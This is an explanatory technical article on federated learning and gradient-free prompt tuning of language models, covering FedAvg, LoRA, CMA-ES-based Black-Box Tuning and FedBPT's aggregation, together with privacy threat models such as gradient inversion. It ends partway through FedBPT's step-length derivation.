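# Federated black-box prompt tuning of language models, and the recovery of private data from shared gradients

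## What are federated learning, prompt tuning and a black-box model?

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data held by several parties without any of them sharing that data. For example, three hospitals might want a program that reads clinical notes and marks which patients need a follow-up visit, but none has enough labelled notes to train a good one alone. Pooling their notes would solve this, but it would also put patients' records in a shared database, which creates regulatory problems and the risk of a breach. *Federated Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes these problems in healthcare, finance and legal services. With federated learning, each hospital instead trains on its own notes and sends only the resulting numbers to a coordinating server, which merges them with the other hospitals' numbers and sends back the result.

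Federated training now often starts from a large language model that someone else has already trained on general text, so the hospitals only adapt it. They can change its weights, train a small add-on, or search for a good prompt, meaning a stretch of input that goes in front of each note. In *FedBPT* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2024), clients search for a prompt by adjusting only 500 numbers, and they never compute a gradient, the quantity on which most training relies. Clients in most other federated schemes send gradients or weight changes, from which a server can often recover the private text, an attack called gradient inversion. FedBPT clients send neither, so the attack can't be applied directly, but this doesn't establish that the notes stay private.

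### One round of federated averaging

A *client* is a device or organisation that holds private data and takes part in the training. The *server* sends out the shared parameters, then collects and combines the clients' *updates*, which are whatever the clients send back after a round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. Cross-silo training, which includes the hospitals' case, typically involves 2 to 100 organisations that are nearly always online. Cross-device training runs on phones and similar hardware, with up to ten billion clients, each of which will probably take part only once.

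The term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, both come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks the clients for the round and sends each of them the current weights, $w_t$.
2. Each client starts from $w_t$ and trains on its own data in small batches. For every batch $b$ it computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and the *gradient*, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each trainable parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client takes a small step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
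3. After one or more passes over its data, client $k$ sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, to the server.
4. The server averages what it receives, giving more say to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total for the round. Suppose the hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 notes, and they return values of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 for one weight. The server sets that weight to 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.35, and the next round starts from this value.

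Clients send weights rather than gradients, but the server can sometimes compute the gradient from the weights. If a client takes a single step on all its data, then $w_t - w_{t+1}^k = \eta g_k$, where $g_k$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. A server that knows $\eta$ can divide by it to recover the gradient. With many local steps, the change in weights mixes gradients from many batches and many intermediate versions of the model. McMahan and colleagues noted early on that an update can reveal a user's data. If the model's input only records which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

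The researchers had clients take many local steps between rounds because phones compute fast but upload slowly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small image network needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when each client took one step per round, but only 20 when each client made five passes over its data in batches of ten. Averaging two networks that had started from different random weights gave a bad result, while averaging two that had started from the same weights produced a network that beat both. FedAvg meets this second condition by sending every client the same weights at the start of each round.

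Federated learning is easiest when every client's data looks like a random sample of the whole. Such data is called IID, for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data rarely is. A children's hospital and a heart clinic write about different patients in different words, and one may order follow-up visits for nearly everybody while the other does so for few. Data whose distribution differs from client to client is *non-IID*, and it can make a client's own loss a poor guide to the loss over everyone's data. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so that most clients saw only two digits. The setting that had taken 20 rounds to reach the target with IID data now took 229. Taking one step per round required 483 rounds on the same split, so the advantage over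 that method had shrunk to about a factor of two.

### From a note to a gradient

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's first layer replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector of numbers learned for that token during training. The running example here is RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that is small by present standards and has embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The later layers transform these vectors and produce a score for every token in the vocabulary.

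The model was originally trained to fill in blanked-out words, and a classifier can use that skill. *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2022) appends "It was" and a blank to a film review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in the blank. The hospitals could append "Follow-up needed:" and compare "yes" with "no". The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct word. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 about 2.3.

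Computing the gradient of that loss requires *back-propagation*, which works backwards through the layers and applies the chain rule at each one. It uses the weights and intermediate values of every layer it passes through, so someone who can only submit text and see the scores can compute the loss but cannot back-propagate.

### What the client trains

*Full fine-tuning* adjusts every weight in the model. RoBERTa-large has 355 million weights, which take up about 1.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. In plain FedAvg, every client downloads and uploads all of them in every round.

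An *adapter* is a small trainable module that a developer adds to a frozen model, one whose own weights stay fixed. The most popular kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It starts from the guess that the change a task requires in a weight matrix is simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes with

$$W_0 + BA$$

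where $W_0$ is the frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or less. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins exactly as it was.

A full 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have 16,384 at rank 8. Hu and colleagues put them on two matrices (the "query" and "value" matrices) in each attention layer, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. RoBERTa-large has 24 such layers, so the total is 786,432 entries. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, LoRA averaged 89.0 against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. Older adapters sit between layers and slow the model down, by 21 to 30% for single short inputs in one test on GPT-2. LoRA avoids this delay because the model's owner can add $BA$ to $W_0$ after training.

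A *soft prompt* is a trainable sequence of vectors placed before the embeddings of the input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The vectors have the same length as embeddings but need not match any word, so nobody can type a soft prompt or read it. Fifty vectors of 1,024 numbers each contain 51,200 trainable numbers. Training them in the ordinary way still requires back-propagating through the whole frozen model, so a client needs the weights even though it changes none of them. Prompts also have drawbacks. Hu and colleagues found a related method, prefix tuning, hard to optimise, and they point out that reserving positions for tuning leaves fewer for the text.

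A *discrete prompt* consists of real tokens, such as "Does this note call for another appointment?" Any text interface accepts it. But there is nothing halfway between two tokens, so a client cannot adjust the prompt in small steps along a gradient. It has to try alternatives or use an indirect method.

| What the client trains | Trainable numbers, RoBERTa-large | Share of the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
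| Every weight | 355 million | 100% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 786,432 | 0.22% |
| Soft prompt, 50 vectors | 51,200 | 0.014% |
| Discrete prompt | none (a choice of tokens) | none |

### How much of the model the client can see

Companies that have spent heavily on a model often keep its weights private. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies federated methods by access to the model as well as by size. In *white-box* tuning, clients have full access and can update the whole model, as in FedAvg. In *gray-box* tuning, they work with part of the model's internals and exchange only adapters or prompts. In *black-box* tuning, they see only inputs and outputs, and must improve the prompt without a gradient.

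The middle category is loosely defined. A hospital that trains a LoRA adapter by ordinary back-propagation usually has all the frozen weights on its own machines, so "gray" describes what the hospital changes and sends better than what it can see. The label fits better when the model's owner withholds part of the model. In off-site tuning, for example, the owner gives clients a trainable adapter and a compressed substitute for the rest of the model.

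The term "black-box" covers two arrangements, and the distinction between them is the one that matters for privacy. The model may run behind a remote interface operated by a *model provider*, which may or may not be the same party as the server. Or it may run on the client's own device in a sealed form that can't be inspected. In the preprint of *FedBPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) pointed to remote services such as ChatGPT. In the conference version a year later, Sun and colleagues pointed to phone apps, where tools such as TensorFlow Lite and Core ML convert a model into a binary file that outsiders can hardly alter.

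The tuning algorithm is the same for sealed and remote models, but only a sealed model keeps the clinical note inside the hospital. With a remote model, each trial of a new prompt sends the note to the provider, regardless of what the hospital shares with the federated server. Guo and colleagues, who list FedBPT among the methods for remote interfaces, warn that users may have to query with private inputs and would then need some form of secure inference, a way to run the model without revealing the input.

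Sun, Shao and colleagues assume a remote interface that takes prompt vectors as input and returns scores for the candidate words. If an interface takes and returns only text, a client can use discrete prompts but not soft ones.

### Who might learn the data

The server is the most obvious privacy risk because every update passes through it. *VFEFL* (2025) defines an *honest-but-curious* server as one that follows the protocol faithfully but may apply techniques such as gradient inversion to what it receives. Some papers call this "semi-honest". A *malicious* server breaks the protocol by altering the model, adapter or prompt it sends out so that the clients' replies reveal more. Many privacy claims cover only honest-but-curious servers.

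Besides reconstructing text, a curious party might attempt *membership inference*, which means deciding whether a given example was in a client's training data (*No Vandalism*, 2024). If the client is a cancer clinic, this can reveal that a certain person was a patient there.

The model provider is a potential adversary whenever clients use a remote interface, because it receives the text itself. Other clients are also potential adversaries, since they see the shared parameters in each round and can try to infer something about the data behind them. (Clients may also sabotage the training with bad updates, but that threatens the model, not anyone's privacy.) An eavesdropper on the network can read whatever the parties fail to encrypt. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) adds the "analyst", a person who sees only the finished product and may be curious even when the server is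 trustworthy.

These parties can also collude, and researchers differ on how much collusion to allow for. *No Vandalism* assumes that the server never colludes with a client, while *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) assumes that it might. The choice matters for *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. If all the clients but one collude with the server, such as two of three hospitals, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to recover the honest client's update.

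Secure aggregation does not protect against leakage from the sum itself or from the finished model. *Differential privacy* addresses this leakage with a mathematical limit, written ε (epsilon), on how much one record or one client can change what the system releases.

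## How can a prompt be tuned without gradients?

A hospital that can run a model but can't access its internals can still compute the loss of any prompt on its own labelled notes. Tuning without gradients means using only these losses to choose the next prompt to try. Tianxiang Sun and colleagues showed how to do this for soft prompts in *Black-Box Tuning*, and every FedBPT client runs a version of their method.

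### Searching 500 numbers instead of 51,200

The goal is the prompt $p$ with the lowest loss on the training data:

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} L(f(p; X), Y)$$

Here $X$ is the batch of notes, $f(p; X)$ is the model's scores for the candidate words, $Y$ is the correct words, and $L$ is the loss. For a soft prompt of fifty vectors on RoBERTa-large, $p$ has $D = 51{,}200$ entries.

That is too many for a search that uses only loss values, because it has to find by trial which directions lower the loss. Typically, only about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of a random step in $D$ dimensions points along the slope, which is 1/226 for 51,200 dimensions and 1/22 for 500. The search method Sun and colleagues chose also keeps a square table of how the entries should vary together. At 51,200 dimensions, this table would hold 2.6 billion numbers and take up about 10 gigabytes, while at 500 it holds 250,000.

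So they search over a short vector $z$ with $d = 500$ entries, and turn it into a prompt with a matrix $A$ that has 51,200 rows and 500 columns:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} L(f(Az + p_0; X), Y)$$

The client fills $A$ with random numbers before the search and never changes it. Changing one entry of $z$ therefore changes all 51,200 prompt numbers at once, in proportions fixed by one column of $A$. The starting prompt $p_0$ consists of the embeddings of fifty tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. In FedBPT, Jingwei Sun and colleagues omit $p_0$ and write $p = Az$.

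### Why a random slice can contain a good prompt

The 500 adjustable numbers can produce only a small fraction of all possible prompts, and that fraction isn't chosen to suit the task. Research on *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of adjustable numbers that a problem needs, gives reason to expect a good prompt among them.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, illustrate intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. Of 1,000 numbers, the first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution and still have a solution. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 1,000 − 990 = 10, and a search restricted to a random ten-dimensional slice finds a solution.

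The same thing happens in ordinary space, where a random line almost always hits a given plane but almost always misses a given line. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) use this idea to define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ for which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. This definition is too strict for practical use because it gives any bounded set of solutions the full dimension of the space. They suggest requiring only a high probability, or accepting near-solutions, instead.

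Nobody can calculate a neural network's intrinsic dimension directly, so Li and colleagues measured it. They froze the network's starting weights and trained only $d$ numbers, which a random matrix mapped to changes in all the weights. They raised $d$ until accuracy reached 90% of what ordinary training achieved. On MNIST, a network with 199,210 weights needed a $d$ of about 750. Across 20 networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 24, the required $d$ varied by a factor of only 1.33.

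*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the same test to language models. RoBERTa-large needed 207 numbers to reach the 90% mark on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, and 774 on QQP, which involves matching questions with the same meaning. The smaller RoBERTa-base needed 896 on both. Larger models and models with more pre-training generally needed fewer numbers.

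This evidence is indirect. Aghajanyan and colleagues adjusted the model's weights, while Black-Box Tuning adjusts a prompt. They also used gradients to search the slice, so their result shows that it contains good solutions but not that a search without gradients will find them. *Exploring Universal Intrinsic Task Subspace via Prompt Tuning* (2021) studies soft prompts, but it learns the slice from prompts already trained on many tasks instead of drawing it at random.

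More recently, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought a model with 8 billion weights to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, by training only 13 numbers. But this took reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Training on worked examples required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. So the number of trained values needed depends on the training method as well as on the task and the model.

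For prompts, the most direct evidence on subspace size comes from Sun and colleagues, who tested subspaces of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 dimensions. They got the best results with 200 dimensions on film reviews and 500 on news topics. The 100-dimensional subspace often contained no good prompt, while the 1,000-dimensional one tended to produce prompts that did worse on new examples.

### One iteration of CMA-ES

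To search the slice, Sun and colleagues use CMA-ES, the *covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*. It scatters candidates in a cloud, tests them, and moves and reshapes the cloud towards the ones that did best. The cloud is a normal distribution, and the algorithm carries five quantities from one iteration to the next:

| Quantity | Size for 500 dimensions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, $m$ | 500 numbers | centre of the cloud, and the current best guess |
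| Step length, $\sigma$ | 1 number | overall width of the cloud |
| Covariance matrix, $C$ | 500 × 500 | shape of the cloud: which directions to stretch, and which entries to change together |
| Step-length path, $q_\sigma$ | 500 numbers | fading record of the mean's recent moves, used to adjust $\sigma$ |
| Covariance path, $q_c$ | 500 numbers | a second such record, used to stretch $C$ |

$C$ starts as the identity matrix, which makes the cloud round, and both paths start at zero. The formulas below follow Hansen (2016), *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, simplified to weight all selected candidates equally, as FedBPT does. Hansen's defaults give better candidates more weight and also use the worst ones to shrink the cloud in unpromising directions.

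1. **Sample.** Draw $\lambda$ candidates, $z_i = m + \sigma y_i$, where each $y_i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $C$.
2. **Evaluate.** Turn each $z_i$ into a prompt, run the model on the training texts, and compute the loss.
3. **Rank.** Sort the candidates by loss and keep the best half, $\mu = \lambda/2$ of them. Write $z_{(1)}$ for the best, $z_{(2)}$ for the next, and so on.
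4. **Move the mean** to the average of the selected candidates, and record the step $s$ in units of the old step length:

$$m' = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} z_{(i)}, \qquad s = \frac{m' - m}{\sigma}$$

5. **Adjust the step length.** Add the step to the path, then compare the path's length with $E$, the length it would have on average if selection were random:

$$q_\sigma \leftarrow (1 - c_\sigma)\,q_\sigma + \sqrt{c_\sigma(2 - c_\sigma)\mu}\; C^{-1/2} s$$

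$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma \exp\!\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert q_\sigma\rVert}{E} - 1\right)\right)$$

6. **Reshape the cloud.** Update the second path, then stretch $C$ along it and along the steps $y_{(i)}$ that led to the selected candidates:

$$q_c \leftarrow (1 - c_c)\,q_c + \sqrt{c_c(2 - c_c)\mu}\; s$$

$$C \leftarrow (1 - c_1 - c_\mu)\,C + c_1\, q_c q_c^{\top} + \frac{c_\mu}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu} y_{(i)} y_{(i)}^{\top}$$

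The constants $c_\sigma$, $c_c$, $c_1$ and $c_\mu$ set how fast old information fades, and $d_\sigma$ damps changes in the step length. Step 5 works because a path adds up successive moves. The path grows long when the mean keeps moving in the same direction, which means the search could have covered the distance in fewer, larger steps. If the moves cancel each other, the path stays short and the search is probably overshooting. The factor $C^{-1/2}$ removes the cloud's shape from the calculation, so a step in a stretched direction doesn't count as unusually long.

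### A worked example

Suppose $z$ has two entries, the cloud starts at $m = (0, 0)$ with $\sigma = 1$, and the client draws four candidates. (Hansen's default for two dimensions is six.) Because $m$ is zero and $\sigma$ is one, each candidate $z_i$ equals its step $y_i$. The losses are made up.

| Candidate | $z$ | Loss | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0) | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | (−1.0, 0.5) | 0.90 | 4 |
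| 3 | (2.0, 0.0) | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.0, −1.5) | 0.80 | 3 |

The best half consists of candidates 3 and 1, so the new mean is their average, (1.5, 0.5). This is also the step $s$.

With two dimensions and two equally weighted candidates, Hansen's formulas give $c_\sigma = 0.444$, $d_\sigma = 1.444$, $c_c = 0.625$, $c_1 = 0.155$ and $c_\mu = 0.056$. The step-length path becomes 1.176 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.76, 0.59), which has length 1.86. Under random selection the average length in two dimensions is 1.25. The path is longer than that, so the step length grows:

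$$\sigma = 1 \times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.444}{1.444}\left(\frac{1.86}{1.25} - 1\right)\right) \approx 1.16$$

The covariance path becomes 1.311 × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.97, 0.66). Adding up the three terms of the last formula gives

$$C = 0.789\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.155\begin{pmatrix}3.87 & 1.29\\ 1.29 & 0.43\end{pmatrix} + 0.056\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.53 & 0.23\\ 0.23 & 0.88\end{pmatrix}$$

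The round cloud has become an ellipse, wider along the first entry than the second. Its long axis points within a degree of the direction the mean just moved, so the next four candidates will tend to lie further along that direction.

Only the order of the losses affected this result. It would have been the same if candidate 2 had scored 90 instead of 0.90. This makes CMA-ES robust to odd loss scales, and it doesn't need a loss with a slope. Sun and colleagues tried plain accuracy as the loss, but with few training examples it gave the search too little information, and cross-entropy did much better.

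The search has far less opportunity to learn the cloud's shape in 500 dimensions. Sun and colleagues allow 8,000 evaluations at 20 candidates per iteration, or 400 iterations. Hansen estimates that $C$ takes roughly $n^2/\mu_{\text{eff}}$ iterations to absorb information from the selected candidates, where $n$ is the dimension and $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of selected candidates. With his default settings, that is about 42,000 iterations. The covariance path can pick up a single favoured direction much sooner, but most of the matrix can't change much in 400 iterations. Most of the progress must therefore come from moving the mean and adjusting the step length.

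### Estimating a slope from two losses

A *zeroth-order method* also uses only losses, but it estimates a slope and then takes an ordinary gradient step. (Some papers, including *SecP-Tuning* (2025), use the term for every method without gradients, CMA-ES included.) The common two-point version draws a random direction $u$, evaluates the loss a small distance $\varepsilon$ away on either side, and computes

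$$\hat g = \frac{L(z + \varepsilon u) - L(z - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\, u$$

For example, let $z = (0, 0)$, $u = (1, 1)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and suppose the losses are 0.68 at (0.1, 0.1) and 0.72 at (−0.1, −0.1). The slope along $u$ is (0.68 − 0.72)/0.2 = −0.2, so the estimate is (−0.2, −0.2). With a learning rate of 0.5, the search moves to (0.1, 0.1).

The estimate needs two evaluations instead of a whole population, and the method stores no covariance matrix. It also uses the size of the difference between the losses, which CMA-ES does not use. However, each estimate measures the slope along only one line. If the entries of $u$ are standard normal and $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimates average out to the true gradient, but a single one is very noisy. In 500 dimensions its typical length is about 22 times that of the gradient, so the search has to take small steps or average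 many estimates. Several federated methods other than FedBPT use this estimate.

### How well it worked, and at what price

Sun and colleagues tested Black-Box Tuning on seven language-understanding tasks, using RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per class. Black-Box Tuning had an average score of 73.0, compared with 62.6 for a hand-written prompt and 59.4 for putting examples in the prompt. Training a soft prompt with gradients scored 63.5, and full fine-tuning scored 78.9.

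The paper's abstract nevertheless states that the method surpasses full fine-tuning. That claim is based on a second version, which averaged 83.9. For the three tasks that compare two sentences, this version starts from a prompt the researchers had already trained on MNLI, a large public dataset for a similar task. On one of them, SNLI, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 83.8%. Training that prompt required gradients and a lot of extra labelled data, and the fully fine-tuned model had no similar head start. The 73.0 is therefore the better measure of what the search achieves without gradients.

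More surprisingly, the search beat gradient-based training of the same kind of prompt. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient-based training overfits such small training sets. But their main comparison varied the number of values adjusted as well as the method, since the gradient method adjusted all 51,200 numbers and CMA-ES adjusted 500. When they ran both inside the slice, CMA-ES was more efficient and stable in low dimensions, while the gradient method could match it at 1,000 dimensions with a suitable learning rate. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the restriction to a slice.

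Black-Box Tuning requires many forward passes. For a two-class task with 32 training examples, 8,000 calls amount to 256,000 single-example forward passes. Full fine-tuning for 200 rounds over the same data takes 6,400 forward passes and as many backward ones. In practice, the researchers stopped each method once it no longer improved, and on film reviews Black-Box Tuning took 10.1 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 9.8 for full fine-tuning. Black-Box Tuning also used less memory on the machine running the model, 3.0 gigabytes against 7.3, because it never back-propagates. On DBPedia, which has 14 classes, it needed 20,000 calls and still reached only 87.8%, compared with 98.0% for full fine-tuning.

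The method also needs an interface that accepts prompt vectors, and each call to a remote model uploads data. Sun and colleagues estimate an upload of 6 kilobytes per call for the film reviews, of which more than 4 are the training texts. For the prompt, they count only the 500 numbers of $z$, so the provider would have to hold $A$ and compute the prompt. A client that sent all 51,200 numbers of the prompt would upload about 209 kilobytes per call, or 1.7 gigabytes over 8,000 calls. Running the model on the client's own device avoids these uploads.

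### BBTv2 and what came after

*BBTv2* (2022), a stronger version from the same line of work, places a soft prompt at every layer of the model instead of only at the input. This raises the number of prompt entries to about 1.2 million for RoBERTa-large. A single search over all of them did not work in preliminary tests, so each of the 24 layers gets its own random matrix and its own 500-number search. The algorithm runs one CMA-ES iteration per layer, from the bottom up, then repeats. The justification for searching each layer separately is that each layer adds its result to its input, so the model's output is a sum of contributions. The searches still affect one another, since a change in a lower layer alters the input to all the layers above it.

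With the same 8,000 calls, BBTv2 averaged 79.0 on the seven tasks without a pre-trained prompt, compared with 71.9 for the original method and 78.9 for full fine-tuning. Results on single tasks varied by several points between training samples, so BBTv2 and full fine-tuning effectively tied. Most of BBTv2's gain over the original method came from DBPedia and the sentence-pair tasks.

*BBTv2* also reports that, with the original random matrix, prompts tuned on BERT-large, another model of similar size, fitted the film-review training set perfectly but hardly improved results on new examples. Scaling the matrix's entries so that the prompts had the same spread as the model's own embeddings made the method work better on models other than RoBERTa. These gains require an interface that lets the client insert vectors at every layer, which is even rarer than one that accepts them at the input.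 FedBPT uses the original, input-only design.

Researchers have since moved towards methods that make fewer calls or need less access. *CBP-Tuning* (2025) notes that direct black-box search often performs poorly on certain tasks and reviews several alternatives. In proxy-tuning, the client trains a small model and applies the resulting change in that model's predictions to the large model's scores. InstructZero searches for a soft prompt that leads an open model to write plain-language instructions for the closed model, so the closed model needs only a text interface.

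*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses a few calls to fit a statistical model of the large model's outputs, then uses that statistical model to help train a small proxy model. This raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 86.9% with 1.38% of the calls that query-heavy methods such as CPT make. CMA-ES remains useful where back-propagation is especially slow. *SecP-Tuning* combines it with Black-Box Tuning's random matrix to tune a model under encryption, where the backward pass and weight updates take up 73% of the running time of full fine-tuning.

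## How does FedBPT combine the searches of many clients?

FedBPT runs CMA-ES on both the clients and the server. Each client searches for a prompt on its own data for a few iterations, as in Black-Box Tuning, and the server then uses the clients' results as candidates in its own search. Jingwei Sun and colleagues present the exchange between server and clients as Algorithm 1, and the CMA-ES update that both run as Algorithm 2.

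The aim is one vector $z$ that gives a low loss over everyone's data:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(z)$$

Here $F_k(z)$ is the loss on client $k$'s data with the prompt $Az$, and $n_k/n$ is the client's share of the examples, as in FedAvg.

### One round of Algorithm 1

Before the first round, the server fills the random matrix $A$ and sends it to every client. It also chooses a starting mean $z_0$, step length $\sigma_0$ and covariance matrix $C_0$. Round $t$ then goes like this:

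1. The server sends the current $z_t$, $\sigma_t$ and $C_t$ to the clients taking part. In the experiments, all ten clients take part in every round.
2. Each client starts its own cloud from these values.
3. The client makes an altered copy of its texts by replacing some tokens with random ones.
4. It draws $\lambda$ candidates from its cloud and turns each into a prompt. It runs the model with each prompt on the real texts and on the altered ones, and divides the first loss by the second. This ratio is the candidate's score.
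5. It ranks the candidates by score and updates its mean, step length and covariance matrix with one ordinary CMA-ES iteration. Then it goes back to step 3 with a fresh altered copy, for $I$ local iterations in all. The experiments use $I = 8$.
6. The client computes the loss of its final mean on the real texts alone.
7. It sends the server this mean, the step lengths from its local iterations, and the loss.
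8. The server computes a corrected step length from the clients' lists and runs one CMA-ES iteration with the clients' means as candidates. This produces $z_{t+1}$, $\sigma_{t+1}$ and $C_{t+1}$.

After the last round $T$, the finished prompt is $Az_T$. For RoBERTa-large, the messages contain the following:

| Message | Contents | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Server to clients, once | matrix $A$ | 25.6 million |
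| Server to clients, every round | mean, step length, covariance matrix | 250,501 |
| Client to server, every round | mean, eight step lengths, one loss | 509 |

The clients could also generate $A$ themselves from a shared random seed.

The paper's text describes clients uploading their "locally optimal parameters", and the overview figure includes the covariance matrix among them. In Algorithm 1, which is more precise, clients don't return the matrix. The server doesn't need it because the server updates its own covariance matrix from the clients' means. Including the matrix would make each upload almost 500 times larger and give a curious server operator more to analyse.

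Algorithm 1 also leaves two details for the implementer to settle. First, Algorithm 2 needs the two paths that record the mean's recent moves, but Algorithm 1 doesn't pass them between server and clients, so it is unclear whether a client keeps its paths between rounds or resets them to zero. Second, the local loop runs from 1 to $I - 1$, which makes seven updates, but the client returns eight step lengths.

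### Why not average the clouds?

Sun and colleagues argue against copying FedAvg and averaging the clients' means, step lengths and covariance matrices, because the average of several covariance matrices is not the covariance matrix of the cloud the server needs. For example, suppose $z$ has a single entry and two clients return clouds centred at −2 and 2, each with variance 1. Averaging gives a cloud centred at 0 with variance 1, so both clients' best guesses lie two standard deviations from the centre. The two clouds combined have a variance of $1 + 2^2 = 5$.

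The FedBPT paper also notes that CMA-ES is a random search and is not guaranteed to reach even a local optimum. Some clients will finish a round with a much worse prompt than others, and averaging the prompts mixes the good ones with the bad.

The mixing is probably the bigger problem in practice. In 500 dimensions, at the learning rates Hansen recommends, eight iterations with ten selected candidates replace less than 0.04% of the covariance matrix. The clients therefore return almost the same matrix they received, and the server's own update barely changes it either. Averaging mainly loses the information about which clients did well.

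### Each client's result as one candidate

The server never runs the language model and has no labelled text, so it can't test a prompt itself and relies on the losses the clients report. It sorts the clients by loss, keeps the best half, and averages their means with equal weights.

Suppose the server's mean is (0, 0) and four clinics return these results:

| Clinic | Mean | Loss |
|---|---|---|
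| A | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.30 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.35 |
| C | (−0.9, 0.2) | 0.70 |
| D | (0.1, −1.0) | 0.65 |

The server keeps A and B and moves its mean to (0.8, 0.6), whereas the average of all four means, (0.2, 0.1), would hardly move the search. It then stretches its covariance matrix along the steps from the old mean to A and B. Hansen explains that measuring from the old mean increases the spread in the direction of progress, while measuring from the new mean shrinks it in that direction and can make the search stop too early.

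Ordinary CMA-ES tests every candidate on the same data. In FedBPT, each client tests only its own result on its own data, so a low loss can come from either a good prompt or easy texts. In the experiments on film reviews, ten clients had about eight training texts each, 80 in total, which also makes the ranking noisy. The server could compare the results more fairly by sending all ten to every client and averaging the losses, but this would require another exchange and ten more tests per client.

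The ranking also departs from the stated aim, which gives more weight to clients with more examples. The server weights all the selected clients equally and ignores the rest. The paper also defines a client's loss as a sum over its examples. If the server ranked clients by that sum, a clinic with four notes would rank above a clinic with forty almost every time, so a sensible implementation has to use the average loss per example.

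### The corrected step length

To update its paths, CMA-ES divides the mean's latest move by the step length that produced the candidates. A client has this step length because it drew the candidates itself. The server's candidates are the end points of several local iterations on the clients, and the step length may have changed between iterations. The server therefore needs an equivalent step length $\sigma'$, at which a single draw would have spread the candidates equally widely.

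Sun and colleagues derive $\sigma'$ from the rule behind the constants in Hansen's path formulas. If selection were random, the quantity

$$\sqrt{\mu}\; C^{-1/2}\, \frac{m' - m}{\sigma}$$

should follow a standard normal distribution, where $m$ and $m'$ are the old and new means. The paths then keep a stable average length under random selection. Let $K$ be the number of clients in the round and $\sigma_{k,j}$ the step length of client $k$ in local iteration $j$. The derivation takes four steps:

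1. In one local iteration, the client's mean moves to the average of $\lambda/2$ candidates. Averaging that many independent draws divides their variance by $\lambda/2$, so the move has covariance $\frac{\sigma_{k,j}^2}{\lambda/2}\,C$.
2. The variances of independent moves add up. Over the whole round, the client's mean moves with covariance $\sum_{j=1}^{I} \frac{\sigma_{k,j}^2}{\lambda/2}\,C$.
3. The server averages the results of $K/2$ selected clients, a set written $S'$. Its mean therefore moves with covariance $\frac{1}{(K/2)^2}\sum_{k \in S'}\sum_{j=1}^{I} \frac{\sigma_{k,j}^2}{\lambda/2}\,C$.
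4. If the server had drawn its candidates directly with step length $\sigma'$, the covariance would have been $\frac{\sigma'^2}{K/2}\,C$. Setting the two equal and solving for $\sigma'$ gives

$$\sigma' = 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k \in S'}\sum_{j=1}^{I} \sigma_{k,j}^2}{K\lambda}}$$

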